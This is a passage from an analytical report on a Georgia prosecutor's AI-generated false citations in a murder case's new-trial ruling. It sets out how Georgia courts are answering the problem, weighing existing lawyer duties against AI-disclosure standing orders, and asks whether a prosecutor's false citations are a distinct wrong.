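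Mosley's office represents the State in the trial court, but it is unclear which lawyer now has the case. The justices' suspension never barred Leslie from working on it there, though Mosley's own measures may have, and no outlet has named a replacement. Mosley has given no sign of conceding. She told the justices that she still believes the facts and the law support the conviction, and that she had assured Herring's family her office would keep defending it.

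### What can happen next

The judge may well deny the motion again. She has already denied it once, the justices found no fault with the result, and Leslie maintained that valid precedent also supported it. Payne could then appeal directly to the Georgia Supreme Court, and the justices could finally consider her claims. They would also have an account of the facts that a prosecutor did not draft, which they lacked in March. This could matter most in deciding whether Tucker left out the instructions by choice or by mistake, because the justices would normally accept the judge's finding on that question.

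In the first appeal, just over six months passed between the denial and oral argument. At the same pace, a denial in January 2027 would put oral argument in a second appeal around July, and Payne would wait longer for a decision.

If the judge instead grants a new trial, the verdict will be set aside, but Georgia law allows the State to appeal, and in a murder case the appeal would again go to the Supreme Court. The judge's reasons would affect whether her ruling survived. The justices would decide for themselves whether the law entitled Payne to a jury instruction. They would defer much more to the judge if she ordered a new trial as a "thirteenth juror", weighing the evidence herself, because she saw the witnesses testify.

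The judge could also grant a new trial on some counts and leave the other convictions in place. The citizen's arrest instruction is most relevant to false imprisonment, because holding someone under a lawful arrest is not a crime. It helps less with the murder counts, where Payne would still have to explain the shooting.

If the State lost its appeal or chose not to bring one, it could try Payne again. Double jeopardy would not prevent a retrial, because an order for a new trial over a missing jury instruction is not an acquittal. Payne could ask for bail while awaiting trial, and the two sides could negotiate a plea to a lesser charge. At a retrial, her lawyers would ask for the instructions that Tucker did not request, and the State would probably call the same eyewitnesses.

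## How Georgia courts are responding: existing duties or disclosure rules

The justices punished Leslie without making any new rule about AI. In *Payne v. State*, Land (2026) strongly encouraged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer may have used AI to write them. Georgia's judges disagree about whether the courts need anything more.

The justices have relied on duties that lawyers already have, and two committees that studied AI in 2024 and 2025 mostly did the same. Some trial judges have gone further and issued standing orders, which apply to every case before them. These orders require anyone who uses AI on a filing to disclose it and include a signed certification that the filer has checked the citations. Nobody disputes that lawyers must check what they cite, but there is disagreement about whether they should have to say so in the filing and whether using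 AI should trigger that requirement.

### The case for existing duties

The Georgia Supreme Court has no rule against responsible use of AI, and Land treated the false citation itself as the violation. Under that approach, a court can punish a false citation whether it came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or an old file.

The Supreme Court of Georgia's Rule 7 requires lawyers and parties, including people who represent themselves, to ensure that filings "shall be carefully checked for truthfulness and accuracy as the rules already require". The last few words show that the justices meant this as a reminder of an older duty. The more specific Rule 6.2, as amended effective January 15, 2026, allows sanctions for an erroneous citation that neither case law nor the record supports, according to the State Bar of Georgia's *Supreme Court of Georgia Amends Rules* (2026).

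The justices had strengthened Rule 6.2, their rule on bad citations, two months before they heard Payne's appeal. Land did not cite the rule against Leslie, probably because she had filed the State's appellate brief a month before the amendment took effect.

Chief Justice Peterson gave state lawmakers his own view in a February 4, 2026 speech, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution covered in *Georgia’s chief justice suggests AI could help those without lawyers* (2026). He said lawyers who file AI-generated briefs citing nonexistent cases expose themselves to serious discipline, but he called the risk to the system "relatively minimal so long as judges read the cases". On this view, a false citation does serious damage only if nobody looks it up, so a judge who reads the cited cases gains little from being told that a lawyer used AI. Peterson was more worried about people using AI to fabricate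 evidence such as recordings and photographs, which are harder to check because no database lists every genuine photograph.

When Peterson spoke, Judge Scott's order was almost five months old and Payne's appeal was pending in Peterson's court. His condition, that judges read what lawyers cite, had already not been met in that case, though one case doesn't show how often judges do read those citations.

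Peterson also suggested that better AI tools might eventually help close the gap in legal help. In 2023, more than a third of civil cases in Georgia's main trial courts involved someone without a lawyer, about 420,000 people in all. Peterson thought it a "safe bet" that many of them could not afford one. Eight counties have no lawyers. Courts therefore have a reason to avoid rules that frighten people away from using AI tools.

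The broadest official study came from the Judicial Council of Georgia, the policy-making body for the state's courts. Peterson's predecessor, Michael Boggs, set up a committee in August 2024 under Justice Andrew Pinson, with judges from most kinds of Georgia court and representatives of prosecutors and public defenders. In its July 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Georgia's Courts*, the committee concluded that the court rules, the evidence rules and the Code of Judicial Conduct were "generally adequate" for current uses of AI.

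The committee reasoned that a general rule can cover AI without naming it. For example, judges may not investigate the facts of a case on their own, so they may not ask a chatbot to do it either. The committee also thought AI was changing too quickly to say whether the judicial code needed new language. It recommended further study and a regular process for reviewing the rules.

This is weaker support for relying on existing duties than it first appears, because the committee was mainly studying how courts should use AI. Most of the limits mentioned in the title of the Georgia Recorder's *Panel floats limits for artificial intelligence in Georgia courtrooms* (2025) applied to the courts. For instance, the committee advised against AI-powered jury selection and sentencing algorithms whose workings nobody can inspect. It mentioned lawyers' fake citations only in its conclusion, in a list of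 recent events that it said had not influenced its recommendations. It encouraged disclosure for AI-generated evidence, but its final list of recommendations has nothing similar for briefs.

The Judicial Council committee left lawyers' duties to a special committee of the State Bar, whose report of June 7, 2025 appears as an appendix. The State Bar committee wrote that the ethical use of AI "is not nuanced" and that lawyers may use AI tools if they understand how the technology works and follow the existing conduct rules. It therefore decided against a formal advisory opinion and proposed an online toolkit that the State Bar could keep up to date.

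Even so, the State Bar committee wanted to amend the rules in three places. A new comment to Rule 1.1 would tie a lawyer's competence to skill with current technology, and the committee called this comment "particularly critical". It also supported an amendment to Rule 1.6(c), on confidential information. The third change would add a reference to services, tools and their output to Rule 5.3, which covers lawyers' responsibility for nonlawyer assistants. That amendment fits Leslie's conduct closely, because it would treat a chatbot's list of cases much like a paralegal's, as work the lawyer has to supervise. The committee did not propose requiring lawyers to tell a court when they have used AI.

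The Georgia Court of Appeals took a similar approach in *Shahid v. Esaam* in June 2025. The judges saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Georgia Court Confronts Lawyer’s Apparent Use of AI*. But they imposed a $2,500 penalty, the largest their rules allowed, on the husband's lawyer for citing nonexistent cases. They noted that such citations deprive the other side of a proper chance to respond.

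Three months later the court raised the maximum penalty to $10,000, according to the Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Rules Update* (2025). The increase does not affect cases like Payne's, because the penalty applies only to frivolous filings in civil cases. The court revised its rules again effective March 26, 2026, and its summary of the changes, *Court of Appeals Revises Rules* (2026), contains nothing on AI. One change could still affect lawyers who discover a false citation after filing. To correct a brief, they must now ask permission, explain why the correction is necessary, identify what they are changing and attach the new version.

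### The judges who require disclosure

Judge Craig Schwall of the Fulton County Superior Court, in Atlanta, took a different approach in the same month that the Judicial Council report came out. His *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Schwall, 2025) applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. Anyone who uses AI "in any capacity to prepare, draft, or review a filing" must say so at the end of the document and name the tool. The filer must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have independently reviewed the document and verified every citation.

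Schwall's form deals separately with two of the errors in Payne's case. The filer swears that each citation exists as cited, which would be false for *Harbuck*, and that it supports "the proposition cited", which would be false for *Hamm*. The order expressly covers criminal cases and proposed orders, so a Fulton County prosecutor who uses AI to draft a ruling for Schwall must certify it. Schwall can strike a noncompliant filing, impose sanctions or refer the filer for discipline. He will not accept a mistake or a lack of technical expertise or time as an excuse.

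Much of this language came from a February 2025 order by Judge Johnson of the federal trial court for northern Georgia. The order required filers to name any AI tool they had used and to certify that they had reviewed the document, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Schwall's form repeats part of Johnson's certification almost word for word. Schwall also requires filers to vouch for each citation, which goes further than the federal form as the tracker describes it.

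Other state judges then copied Schwall's order. Adams (2025) issued an order with the same title for his division of the DeKalb County Superior Court in September. In Fulton County, Ellerbe (2026) followed in June and Emadi (2026) in July. The four orders are nearly identical, although Ellerbe adds motions to the list of documents, and none of them gives reasons. Ellerbe and Emadi acted within three months of the Payne decision, but neither mentions it, so it is unclear whether the case prompted them.

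In her October 2025 *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Judge Michelle Harrison of the Douglas County Juvenile Court wrote that generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces new text, makes fabricated citations more likely (Harrison, 2025). She also worried that the company behind a program might keep confidential information, including the identities of children. Her order therefore forbids filers to disclose such information to a generative AI program, a protection that rules about citations would not provide.

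Harrison's certification is less demanding than Schwall's in most respects. It applies only to generative AI, and filers don't have to name the tool or swear under penalty of perjury. But they must confirm that they have checked "quoted language", which Schwall's form does not mention separately. This could matter for invented quotations like Leslie's, because a hurried lawyer might confirm that *Manzano* exists and deals with justification, then sign Schwall's form without looking for the quoted sentence.

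The Cherokee County Superior Court adopted a court-wide disclosure rule in October 2026, and its judges cited Payne's case as a reason, according to WSB-TV. Their order is the clearest sign that the case has changed practice outside Clayton County.

| Who issued the order | What triggers the duty | What the filer must state | Criminal cases | Proposed orders | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwall, Adams, Ellerbe and Emadi | Using any AI to prepare, draft or review a filing | Name of the tool, independent review, and accuracy of every citation, under penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | Striking the filing, sanctions or disciplinary referral |
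| Harrison | Using generative AI to help create a document | Independent review, including citations and quotations | Covers all filings in juvenile court | Not named, but "any document" seems to include them | Striking the filing, sanctions or disciplinary referral |
| Cherokee County Superior Court | Using AI to prepare, draft or review a filing | Use of AI and accuracy of citations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

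None of these orders applies in Clayton County, and Leslie filed her first brief in May 2025, before Schwall issued his order. If Judge Scott had adopted the same order that July, Leslie would have had to certify both of her August briefs and the proposed order.

The form is awkward for a proposed order. Schwall and the judges who copied him want the certification at the end of the document, before the signature block, which in a proposed order is for the judge rather than the lawyer. Read literally, the instruction would put the lawyer's sworn statement about AI just above the judge's signature on what is about to become the court's ruling. A judge could ask for a separate page or delete the statement before signing, but the orders include no instructions for this.

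Disclosure rules also cover Georgia's courts unevenly. The state has 50 superior court circuits and about 220 superior court judges, according to the Judicial Council of Georgia. An order for one judge's division does not bind other judges in the same court, so a prosecutor may have to certify a brief in one Fulton County courtroom but not in another.

### What each side gets right

Critics of disclosure rules usually object that they burden honest users and fail to catch careless ones. Lawyers who check every case must still disclose that they used AI, and may fear that the judge will trust the brief less. Careless lawyers may never read the standing order, or may paste in the certification without checking their citations. The risk is greatest for people without lawyers, who must swear under penalty of perjury that cases support legal propositions they may not fully understand.

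Leslie's conduct gives this complaint some support. Her sworn March affidavit was meant to identify her false citations, but it also contained errors. If an oath did not make her check carefully then, it might not have done so in an ordinary filing.

The best argument for requiring a certification is that it makes a careless lawyer easier to punish. Without one, a lawyer can say she believed her cases were real, and the court has to work out what she knew. A lawyer who certifies that she has verified every citation knows whether she did. If Leslie had signed Schwall's certification on the proposed order without checking the citations, it would have been much easier to show that she was dishonest.

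Disclosure can also warn the reader. If a note at the end of Leslie's draft had disclosed that AI helped produce it, Judge Scott or Fleischman might have looked up a few cases before the judge signed it. But the warning becomes less useful as more filings include it, and the orders based on Schwall's are so broad that almost every filing could soon require a disclosure.

None of those four orders defines AI. The Judicial Council committee listed AI-powered versions of Westlaw and Lexis+, two standard legal research services, among the generally acceptable tools for courts. A lawyer who uses either one for a brief in Schwall's court may have to disclose it, because Schwall asks about AI "in any capacity". The State Bar committee expected generative AI tools to become ubiquitous "in short order", and Land advised trial judges to read every proposed order on the assumption that AI may have helped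 write it. A disclosure notice adds little for judges who make that assumption.

The AI trigger can also miss false citations that come from AI indirectly. A colleague who copied Leslie's citations into a new brief by hand might reasonably think she had not used AI and so add no certification.

In March 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its Rule 2.515 so that anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. Sanctions include reprimand, contempt and striking the document, according to Walter in *Rules Round-Up*. The rule keeps the most useful part of Schwall's order, the personal assurance about citations, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as AI. It looks like the better design for dealing with false citations, though it doesn't address the confidentiality risk that concerned Harrison.

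Some Florida courts had already chosen disclosure rules. Christopher Benjamin, a county judge in Miami-Dade, defended his circuit's January 2026 disclosure order by arguing that it reinforces lawyers' longstanding duties of competence and candour (Benjamin, in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*). The Georgia orders follow similar reasoning. Schwall reminds lawyers that using AI does not relieve them of their professional obligations, and gives conduct Rules 1.1 and 3.1 as examples. He does not list Rule 3.3, the candour rule that Justice LaGrua said Leslie had violated.

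Judges can also limit disclosure rules to the uses of AI that seem most dangerous. Judge Marty McGee of Cabarrus County, North Carolina, requires disclosure when AI creates, alters or analyses evidence, but not when lawyers use it for drafting or research, according to RAILS (2026), a network for responsible AI in legal services. This matches Peterson's view that fabricated evidence is the more serious threat.

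Those who prefer to rely on existing duties have a harder time explaining Payne's case. Leslie was already responsible for the accuracy of her filings when she submitted her first brief in May 2025. In June the Court of Appeals publicly penalised another Georgia lawyer for nonexistent citations, yet Leslie did not verify the citations she filed in August.

One answer is that every rule gets broken, and that courts punish one lawyer partly to deter others. A six-month suspension from the state's highest court is a much stronger warning than a $2,500 penalty. Disclosing AI use would not have verified Leslie's citations either. Evidence from other courts is needed to tell whether punishment or certification reduces false citations.

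The answer is less convincing in practice because the appeals courts' rules did not apply directly to the briefs and proposed order that Leslie filed in the trial court. A trial judge could still report a lawyer to the State Bar or use the general power over lawyers that Land relied on. Unlike Schwall's order, though, those powers don't specify what a prosecutor must check before filing.

Even the Judicial Council committee favoured disclosure when the person using AI works for a court. It drafted a model policy that courts can adapt, under which users must report any AI tool to a supervisor. The policy can cover anyone who uses AI "on behalf of or in the work of the court". The committee probably had staff and contractors in mind, but a lawyer who writes a proposed order at a judge's request arguably fits that description, since the text becomes the court's own if the judge signs it. On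 that reading, Leslie would have had to report her use of AI if Judge Scott's court had adopted the policy.

Magistrate Judge Regina Cannon, of the federal court in northern Georgia, took a middle approach in July 2025. A woman representing herself had filed a motion with an apparently hallucinated citation. Cannon imposed no penalty, but ordered the woman to disclose any use of generative AI in future filings, identify the parts it had drafted and certify that she had checked every assertion. Ropes & Gray lists this order too. This approach burdens only people who have already made the mistake. But it depends on somebody catching the first false citation, and in Payne's case nobody publicly did so for more than ten months.

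### Prospects for a statewide rule

Georgia could replace the patchwork through its Uniform Superior Court Rules, which apply in every county. Under *Rule 1.6. Amendments*, a permanent committee of the Council of Superior Court Judges recommends changes to the Georgia Supreme Court. The State Bar and the rules committees for other kinds of court receive notice and can comment. A statewide disclosure rule would normally need support from the trial judges' committee and then from the justices, who have so far preferred general duties. The justices might accept a rule like Florida's more readily, because it would spell out a duty they already enforce without singling out AI.

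The Judicial Council could also return to the subject. Its temporary AI committee has become a permanent subcommittee of its technology committee, according to the Georgia Courts Journal (2026). Judge Stephen Kelley, who was vice-chair of the original committee, leads the subcommittee with Judge Kevin Morris. The original committee reached its "generally adequate" conclusion before Judge Scott signed the order in Payne's case, so the subcommittee has a Georgia example that the committee didn't have. It could consider whether proposed orders need their own safeguard.

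Changes to the lawyers' conduct rules have moved slowly. The State Bar committee hoped the bar's Board of Governors would consider the Rule 5.3 amendment in fall 2025. In December 2025 the Georgia Supreme Court approved amendments that included changes on disciplinary levels and lawyers' trust accounts, according to the State Bar of Georgia's *Supreme Court of Georgia Approves Amendments to the Rules and Regulations* (2026). Legal AI Governance, an unofficial tracker, reported in spring 2026 that the State Bar had launched its AI toolkit in November 2025 but that Georgia had not yet adopted the comment on technological competence. Lawyers therefore received the committee's voluntary guidance before the rule change that the committee considered critical.

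Prosecutors could also get guidance from the Prosecuting Attorneys' Council of Georgia, which had a representative on the original AI committee. The Council manages centralised computer services for prosecutors, according to the committee's report, so it may be able to influence which research tools they use as well as advise them on checking the results. Mosley told the justices that her office would expand its internet and social media policies to deal specifically with AI, but such a policy would bind only the Clayton County office.

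## Why false authority from a prosecutor may be a distinct wrong

Judge Schwall requires the same certification from prosecutors, divorce lawyers and people without a lawyer, and Florida's rule doesn't distinguish between them either. Some legal scholars think a prosecutor's false citations are more serious, because a prosecutor files them on the government's behalf against someone it wants to imprison.

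The fullest argument for this view comes from California, where Nevada County prosecutors cited nonexistent cases in a 2025 brief meant to keep Kyle Kjoller in jail before trial. Twenty-two scholars wrote to the state's Supreme Court in his support. Their *Letter of Amici Curiae in Support of Petition for Review* (Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel, 2025) asked for an investigation and argued that false authority from prosecutors could lead to wrongful convictions, as hidden evidence and bad forensic science already have. The signers included Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of Berkeley's law school, and Barry Scheck, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners.

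### The duty to seek justice

American courts have long expected more of prosecutors than skilled advocacy. The case usually cited for this is *Berger v. United States* (1935), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction in a counterfeiting case. The prosecutor had misquoted witnesses, bullied them and hinted to the jury that he knew things he had not proved. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the government's aim in a criminal case is to see that "justice shall be done" and not simply to win.

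The scholars relied on another phrase from *Berger*, that prosecutors must avoid "improper methods calculated to produce a wrongful conviction". If "calculated" means intended, the phrase doesn't cover a prosecutor who carelessly trusted an AI tool. The word can also mean likely to have that effect, which would fit Leslie's conduct better. However, the jury had convicted Payne long before Leslie filed anything.

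The principle behind *Berger* applies here more easily than its wording does. A private lawyer can defend one-sided advocacy as loyalty to a client. According to *Lawyers as Criminal Prosecutors*, a chapter in a legal ethics book, prosecutors do not have a traditional client because they don't owe the state undivided loyalty. If the law favours the defendant on some point, a prosecutor has no client who is entitled to have the judge believe otherwise.

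Georgia's version of this duty is in the State Bar of Georgia's *Rule 3.8. Special Responsibilities of a Prosecutor* (2026). A comment on the rule gives the prosecutor the responsibility of "a minister of justice and not simply that of an advocate". The rule itself is much more specific. Prosecutors may not pursue a charge they know lacks probable cause or obstruct an accused person's efforts to get a lawyer. They must disclose evidence that points to innocence and act on strong new evidence that a convicted person is innocent. Other paragraphs limit what prosecutors may say publicly and when they may subpoena lawyers. The maximum penalty for violating the rule is disbarment.

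None of this concerns legal citations. The closest language is in the comment, which obliges prosecutors to see that the defendant receives "procedural justice". Procedural justice surely includes a judge's honest reading of the law, so a prosecutor who supplies invented law has arguably failed in this duty. But the drafters called the extent of the duty "a matter of debate" and warned of possible misconduct charges only for "knowing disregard" of it or systematic abuse. Comments also help interpret a rule but don't add to its requirements. A bar investigator would therefore have difficulty charging Leslie under Rule 3.8 for carelessness alone.

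Georgia prosecutors have asked for stricter treatment under this rule of a different wrong, a prosecutor's failure to disclose evidence that could clear a defendant. District Attorney Sherry Boston led a campaign with the Prosecuting Attorneys' Council to raise the maximum penalty for it, according to the DeKalb County District Attorney's Office.

The American Bar Association's standards for criminal lawyers support the scholars better. They describe a prosecutor's duty of candour as "heightened" and a defence lawyer's as "tempered" by obligations to the client. Defence lawyers should not make a statement of law they know to be false, while prosecutors should make only those they reasonably believe to be true. Under the prosecutors' standard, nobody would have to prove that Leslie lied. She may have believed in *Harbuck*, but it is hard to call that belief reasonable when she had never looked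 the case up. The standards are not binding, though, and the justices did not cite them.

### Prison and the cost of delay

Courts can order money wrongly won in a lawsuit to be repaid with interest, but they can't give back time in prison. Payne was already serving a life sentence when Leslie filed her first brief, and was still in prison ten months later when the justices found the false citations. Kjoller was in jail when prosecutors filed theirs. The trial court later reversed itself and held a new bail hearing, according to Horvitz & Levy, a California law firm.

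This is a good reason to take false citations in criminal cases seriously, but it doesn't single out prosecutors. A defence lawyer's false citations put the same person's liberty at risk. Some civil cases, including those that decide whether parents keep their children, have stakes as high as many criminal ones. *California Courts Send Clear Message*, a commentary on Kjoller's case by the law firm Jenner & Block, accepts that criminal stakes heighten judges' concern but concludes that the reasoning applies "with equal force" to civil practice.

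A defence lawyer's false citation hurts the defendant mainly when the court catches it, because the argument then collapses and the judge may distrust the rest of the brief. A prosecutor's false citation does the most damage when nobody catches it, but even when catching it helps the defendant, it delays the case, and the defendant may be in jail during the delay.

In an ordinary lawsuit, delay often hurts the side that caused it. For example, a plaintiff whose lawyer cites invented cases waits longer for any money. After a conviction, the State loses little by waiting, because the sentence continues. Leslie's errors embarrassed her office and lost it a favourable ruling, but Payne stayed in prison while the courts dealt with them. If Payne's motion was bound to fail anyway, she waited longer for an answer but would have been in prison regardless. If it should have succeeded, she has spent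 more than a year in prison under a conviction that the judge should have set aside in September 2025.

### Whether courts trust the State more

Another argument is that judges are more likely to believe a prosecutor's account of the law, so a false one is more likely to succeed. A news report about Kjoller's case, reposted by the ethics blogger Currier, described prosecutors as lawyers "whose words carry great sway with judges and juries". In *Berger*, Sutherland similarly thought jurors would expect a prosecutor to act fairly and would give the prosecutor's improper hints too much weight.

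Both claims are plausible, but neither is evidence about how judges treat citations. Sutherland wrote only about jurors. Judges also have a formal duty not to defer. In a case about another defendant's motion for new trial, the Supreme Court of Georgia (2025) repeated that it is "not bound by the litigating position" of the State and must decide for itself whether the lower court's judgment is legally sound. A trial judge with a crowded calendar may not always meet that duty.

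In Payne's case, Judge Scott signed an order that a prosecutor had written, but this doesn't clearly show misplaced trust in prosecutors. Private lawyers draft orders too, and Judge Scott seems to have revised more than half the pages. A private lawyer's false citations can also get into a ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the divorce case in which the Court of Appeals penalised the husband's lawyer, that lawyer had apparently drafted an order citing nonexistent cases, and the trial judge signed it.

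Prosecutors appear before the same judges for years, and a judge who has found one reliable may stop checking that prosecutor's citations. The same could happen with any lawyer who is in court every week. The claim that prosecutors receive extra trust remains an assumption without a comparison of how often judges accept false citations from them and from private lawyers in similar disputes.

### Who can check the State's citations

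If a judge does not look up a case, the opposing lawyer might. But many people appealing convictions depend on a lawyer the state pays for, and in 2026 Georgia's legislators and judges examined delays and poor representation in that system. Their inquiry was not about AI.

In March, Chief Justice Peterson wrote in *Sanders v. State* that "the system is broken" and that the court itself "did a lot of the breaking". Six other justices joined his opinion, which prompted a proposal for a legislative study. *House Resolution 1703* (Gunter, Smith and colleagues, 2026) quoted him in proposing the study. The committee held its first meeting on July 10 (Georgia House of Representatives, *House Blue-Ribbon Study Committee on Criminal Post-Conviction Litigation to Hold First Meeting*, 2026).

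An ineffective-assistance claim usually needs a new lawyer, who starts out not knowing the case. If a public defender handled the trial, the new lawyer cannot come from the same local office. Gunter and colleagues wrote that cases are regularly delayed for years because new lawyers have to learn them. The new lawyer may therefore be reading the State's brief while still learning what happened at trial.

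There are also too few lawyers. *‘Beyond sad’* (Manins, 2026) reports that the Georgia Public Defender Council, the state agency that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, had four staff attorneys handling appeals in October 2026. It had 11 the year before and would have 14 if fully staffed. The council also pays about 65 outside lawyers a flat $5,000 per appeal, or more for an especially complex one. Each has 15 to 20 of the council's appeals, or very roughly 1,000 to 1,300 in total. By industry standards, a full caseload is around 25 appeals, so an outside lawyer with even a few other clients may be close to the limit.

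The flat fee discourages thorough checking. If the State's brief cites 40 cases, a lawyer who spends a minute on each could find the nonexistent ones in less than an hour. Reading all 40 opinions for misattributed citations, at 15 minutes each, would take ten hours and earn the lawyer nothing extra. Heavy caseloads are therefore a much better excuse for missing a misattributed case like *Hamm* than a nonexistent one like *Harbuck*.

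Judges' complaints suggest that some appointed lawyers were not even checking their own work. Manins found more than 30 opinions and orders about the problem. In some, judges treated an appeal as abandoned because the lawyer had not properly argued it. In others, they sent the case back so the defendant could get a new lawyer or choose to go without one.

*‘I failed’* (Manins, 2026) reports that Marilyn Tyler, one of the council's staff attorneys, resigned after the justices rejected her work in several cases. Her deficient filings had delayed at least ten appeals, including several in murder cases. Tyler wrote that she had struggled with her caseload and failed to warn her superiors. In one appeal, she filed nine pages that covered the facts in two sentences and included lines of random keystrokes. The State's brief in that appeal was 29 pages long, and if it had cited invented cases, Tyler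 would probably not have noticed.

In *Gines v. The State* (Bethel, 2026), the justices upheld the murder convictions of three men, two of whom show different ways a defendant can lack help. Dontravious Mahone had an appointed lawyer who tried to argue 18 claims in 25 pages and left out essential parts of many of them. Justice Bethel called the lawyer's spelling and drafting errors "confounding and inexcusable". Michael Dawson represented himself on appeal with a stand-by lawyer's assistance, and the justices said they read his brief generously because of that. The Georgia Supreme Court held in *Gibson v. Turpin* (1999) that prisoners have no right to an appointed lawyer when they challenge a conviction after the appeal through a habeas corpus petition. A prisoner without a lawyer would have to check the cases the State cites with whatever legal research resources the prison provides.

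In response, the council has required outside lawyers since June to submit their filings for a basic review first, though Cynthia Harrison, who runs the appeals division, told Manins that there is not enough "manpower" to review each brief in depth. The council's attorneys are also due to get better pay from January 1. These changes should improve defence filings, but a basic review of a defence brief won't necessarily check the State's citations.

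Prosecutors' offices can be overstretched too. Above the Law's *Prosecutorial error AI hallucinations are popping up in criminal cases* (2025) expressed amazement that the side that already had the advantage was taking shortcuts. But *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Madison Maxwell, a former Nevada County prosecutor who filed some of the faulty briefs, blamed a heavier workload after senior staff left. That may explain her errors, but it doesn't make them any easier for a defendant to find.

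Payne's case doesn't fit this argument well. She had two lawyers in private practice, and neither publicly identified the false citations before the justices did. They may not have expected a prosecutor to cite cases that don't exist. Lawyers also don't necessarily have a professional duty to look for an opponent's misconduct. In Illinois, they must report serious misconduct they know about but have no affirmative duty to investigate, according to the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. But lawyers still have to read the other side's important cases to answer them, and giving overloaded defenders more resources would help only if they used those resources to do that reading.

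The Georgia Supreme Court was the last check in Payne's case, but it will soon stop hearing most murder appeals. *Georgia high court drops most murder cases in potentially costly move* (Manins, 2026) reports that these appeals will go to the Court of Appeals from July 2027, and that the chief judge there says the court will need millions of dollars more. The Court of Appeals found the nonexistent cases in *Shahid*, so the move won't necessarily make detection worse. But if Payne appeals again after the change, the Supreme Court might not hear the case.

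### Why the rule on false testimony does not fit easily

Kjoller's lawyers wrote that prosecutors' reliance on inaccurate authority is "an existential threat to the due process rights of criminal defendants", according to the Davis Vanguard's *California Prosecutors’ AI Mistakes Raise Concerns about Due Process Rights* (2025). Due process is the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take someone's liberty without fair procedures. Courts can overturn a conviction because of a due process violation, so the claim is much more serious than a complaint that a lawyer broke filing rules.

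The obvious precedent is *Napue v. Illinois* (1959). At a murder trial, a witness testified that nobody had promised him anything for his testimony. The prosecutor had promised to recommend a shorter sentence for him, knew the answer was false, and did not correct it. The United States Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Under *Napue* and later decisions, a prosecutor may not knowingly use false testimony or leave it uncorrected, and a conviction cannot stand if there is a reasonable likelihood that the falsehood affected the jury's judgment.

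Leslie's false citations differ from that testimony in several ways. One is that the justices did not find that she knew the citations were false. This may be the easiest difference to overcome, because the United States Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Agurs* (1976) that the rule also covers perjury the prosecution should have known about. Leslie should certainly have known about *Harbuck*.

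The difference between evidence and law is harder to overcome. *Napue* prevents the State from exploiting what it alone knows. The jurors in that case could not have discovered the promise, because only the witness and the State knew about it. But Judge Scott and Payne's lawyers could have discovered in a minute that *Harbuck* did not exist, because the Georgia Reports are open to everyone.

Leslie's citations also came at a later stage of the case than the falsehood in *Napue*, which may have helped produce the verdict. Her citations could have affected only the ruling on Payne's request for a new trial, so they are a better reason to redo that ruling than to overturn the verdict.

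The scholars answered part of this by pointing out that in California a prosecutor who misstates the law commits misconduct even without bad faith, citing *People v. Centeno* (2014). But the prosecutor in that case misled a jury, by using an outline of the state of California to explain reasonable doubt. Jurors aren't allowed to research the law themselves, so they depend on what people tell them in court. The rule makes less sense for a brief to a judge, whose job includes checking the law.

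But that distinction holds only if judges check citations. If neither the judge nor an overloaded defence lawyer looks up a citation, the judge depends on the prosecutor's word much as a juror would. The scholars also noted that most criminal cases end in plea agreements with no further review. A false citation in a brief about bail could keep a defendant in jail and pressure them to plead guilty without ever coming before an appeals court.

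AI may also be more likely to invent cases when little or no real authority supports the lawyer's argument, according to a California appeals court quoted in the scholars' letter. The invented case then hides the weakness of the State's position, which is what a defendant would most want the judge to see. This makes false authority more like hidden evidence, though a judge or defence lawyer can still discover that the case is fake without the State's help.

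The scholars' comparison with forensic science is less persuasive. They cited research in which prosecution analysts had given invalid testimony in 60 percent of the exoneration cases studied, and a scandal at the Houston police crime laboratory that led to several exonerations. Poor training and weak quality control contributed to those failures and could also lead to false citations. But a defendant can check *Harbuck* with only a legal database, whereas challenging a laboratory result requires an expert and perhaps a new test of the evidence.

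### The case for treating all lawyers alike

Rule 3.3's duty of candour applies to every lawyer, and Justice LaGrua relied on it when she criticised Leslie. The State Bar of Georgia's *Preamble A Lawyers Responsibilities* also makes every lawyer responsible for observing the conduct rules. A nonexistent case misleads a judge in the same way no matter who cites it. A separate standard for prosecutors might lead other lawyers to think they can be less careful.

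Defence lawyers can seriously harm their clients with false citations. In *People v. Alvarez* (2025), which the scholars themselves cited, a California appeals court sanctioned a criminal defendant's lawyer for citing one nonexistent case and two irrelevant ones. The judges called this "particularly disturbing because it involves the rights of a criminal defendant". The lawyer also betrayed someone who was relying on them for help, which is a kind of betrayal a prosecutor cannot commit. A rule only for prosecutors would not protect such a client.

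Errors about the law are easier to find and correct than hidden facts, because the law is public. In the same opinion that dealt with Mahone and Dawson, Bethel acknowledged that the justices had misdescribed a United States Supreme Court decision in their 2025 ruling in *Watkins v. State*. They overruled the mistaken part about a year later. They could find the mistake by reading the two decisions, whereas evidence that a prosecutor withholds may never come out. Above the Law made a similar comparison, writing that lazy use of AI "pales in comparison" with the withholding of exonerating evidence in the cases of more than 200 people sentenced to death.

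The Payne decision is the strongest support in Georgia for treating prosecutors like other lawyers. Justice Land relied on the court's filing rule and its general powers over lawyers. Neither the majority nor the partial dissent mentioned Rule 3.8. The dissenters emphasized Mosley's status as an elected official, and Land answered that it "has no bearing" on a district attorney's obligations to the courts.

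Land also judged Leslie's work by what the justices expect of any Georgia lawyer, in almost the same language Bethel had used about a defence lawyer eight weeks earlier. The Georgia Supreme Court said Leslie's citations fell far beneath "the conduct we expect from Georgia lawyers". Bethel had written that Mahone's lawyer had not provided "the kind of advocacy we expect of Georgia lawyers".

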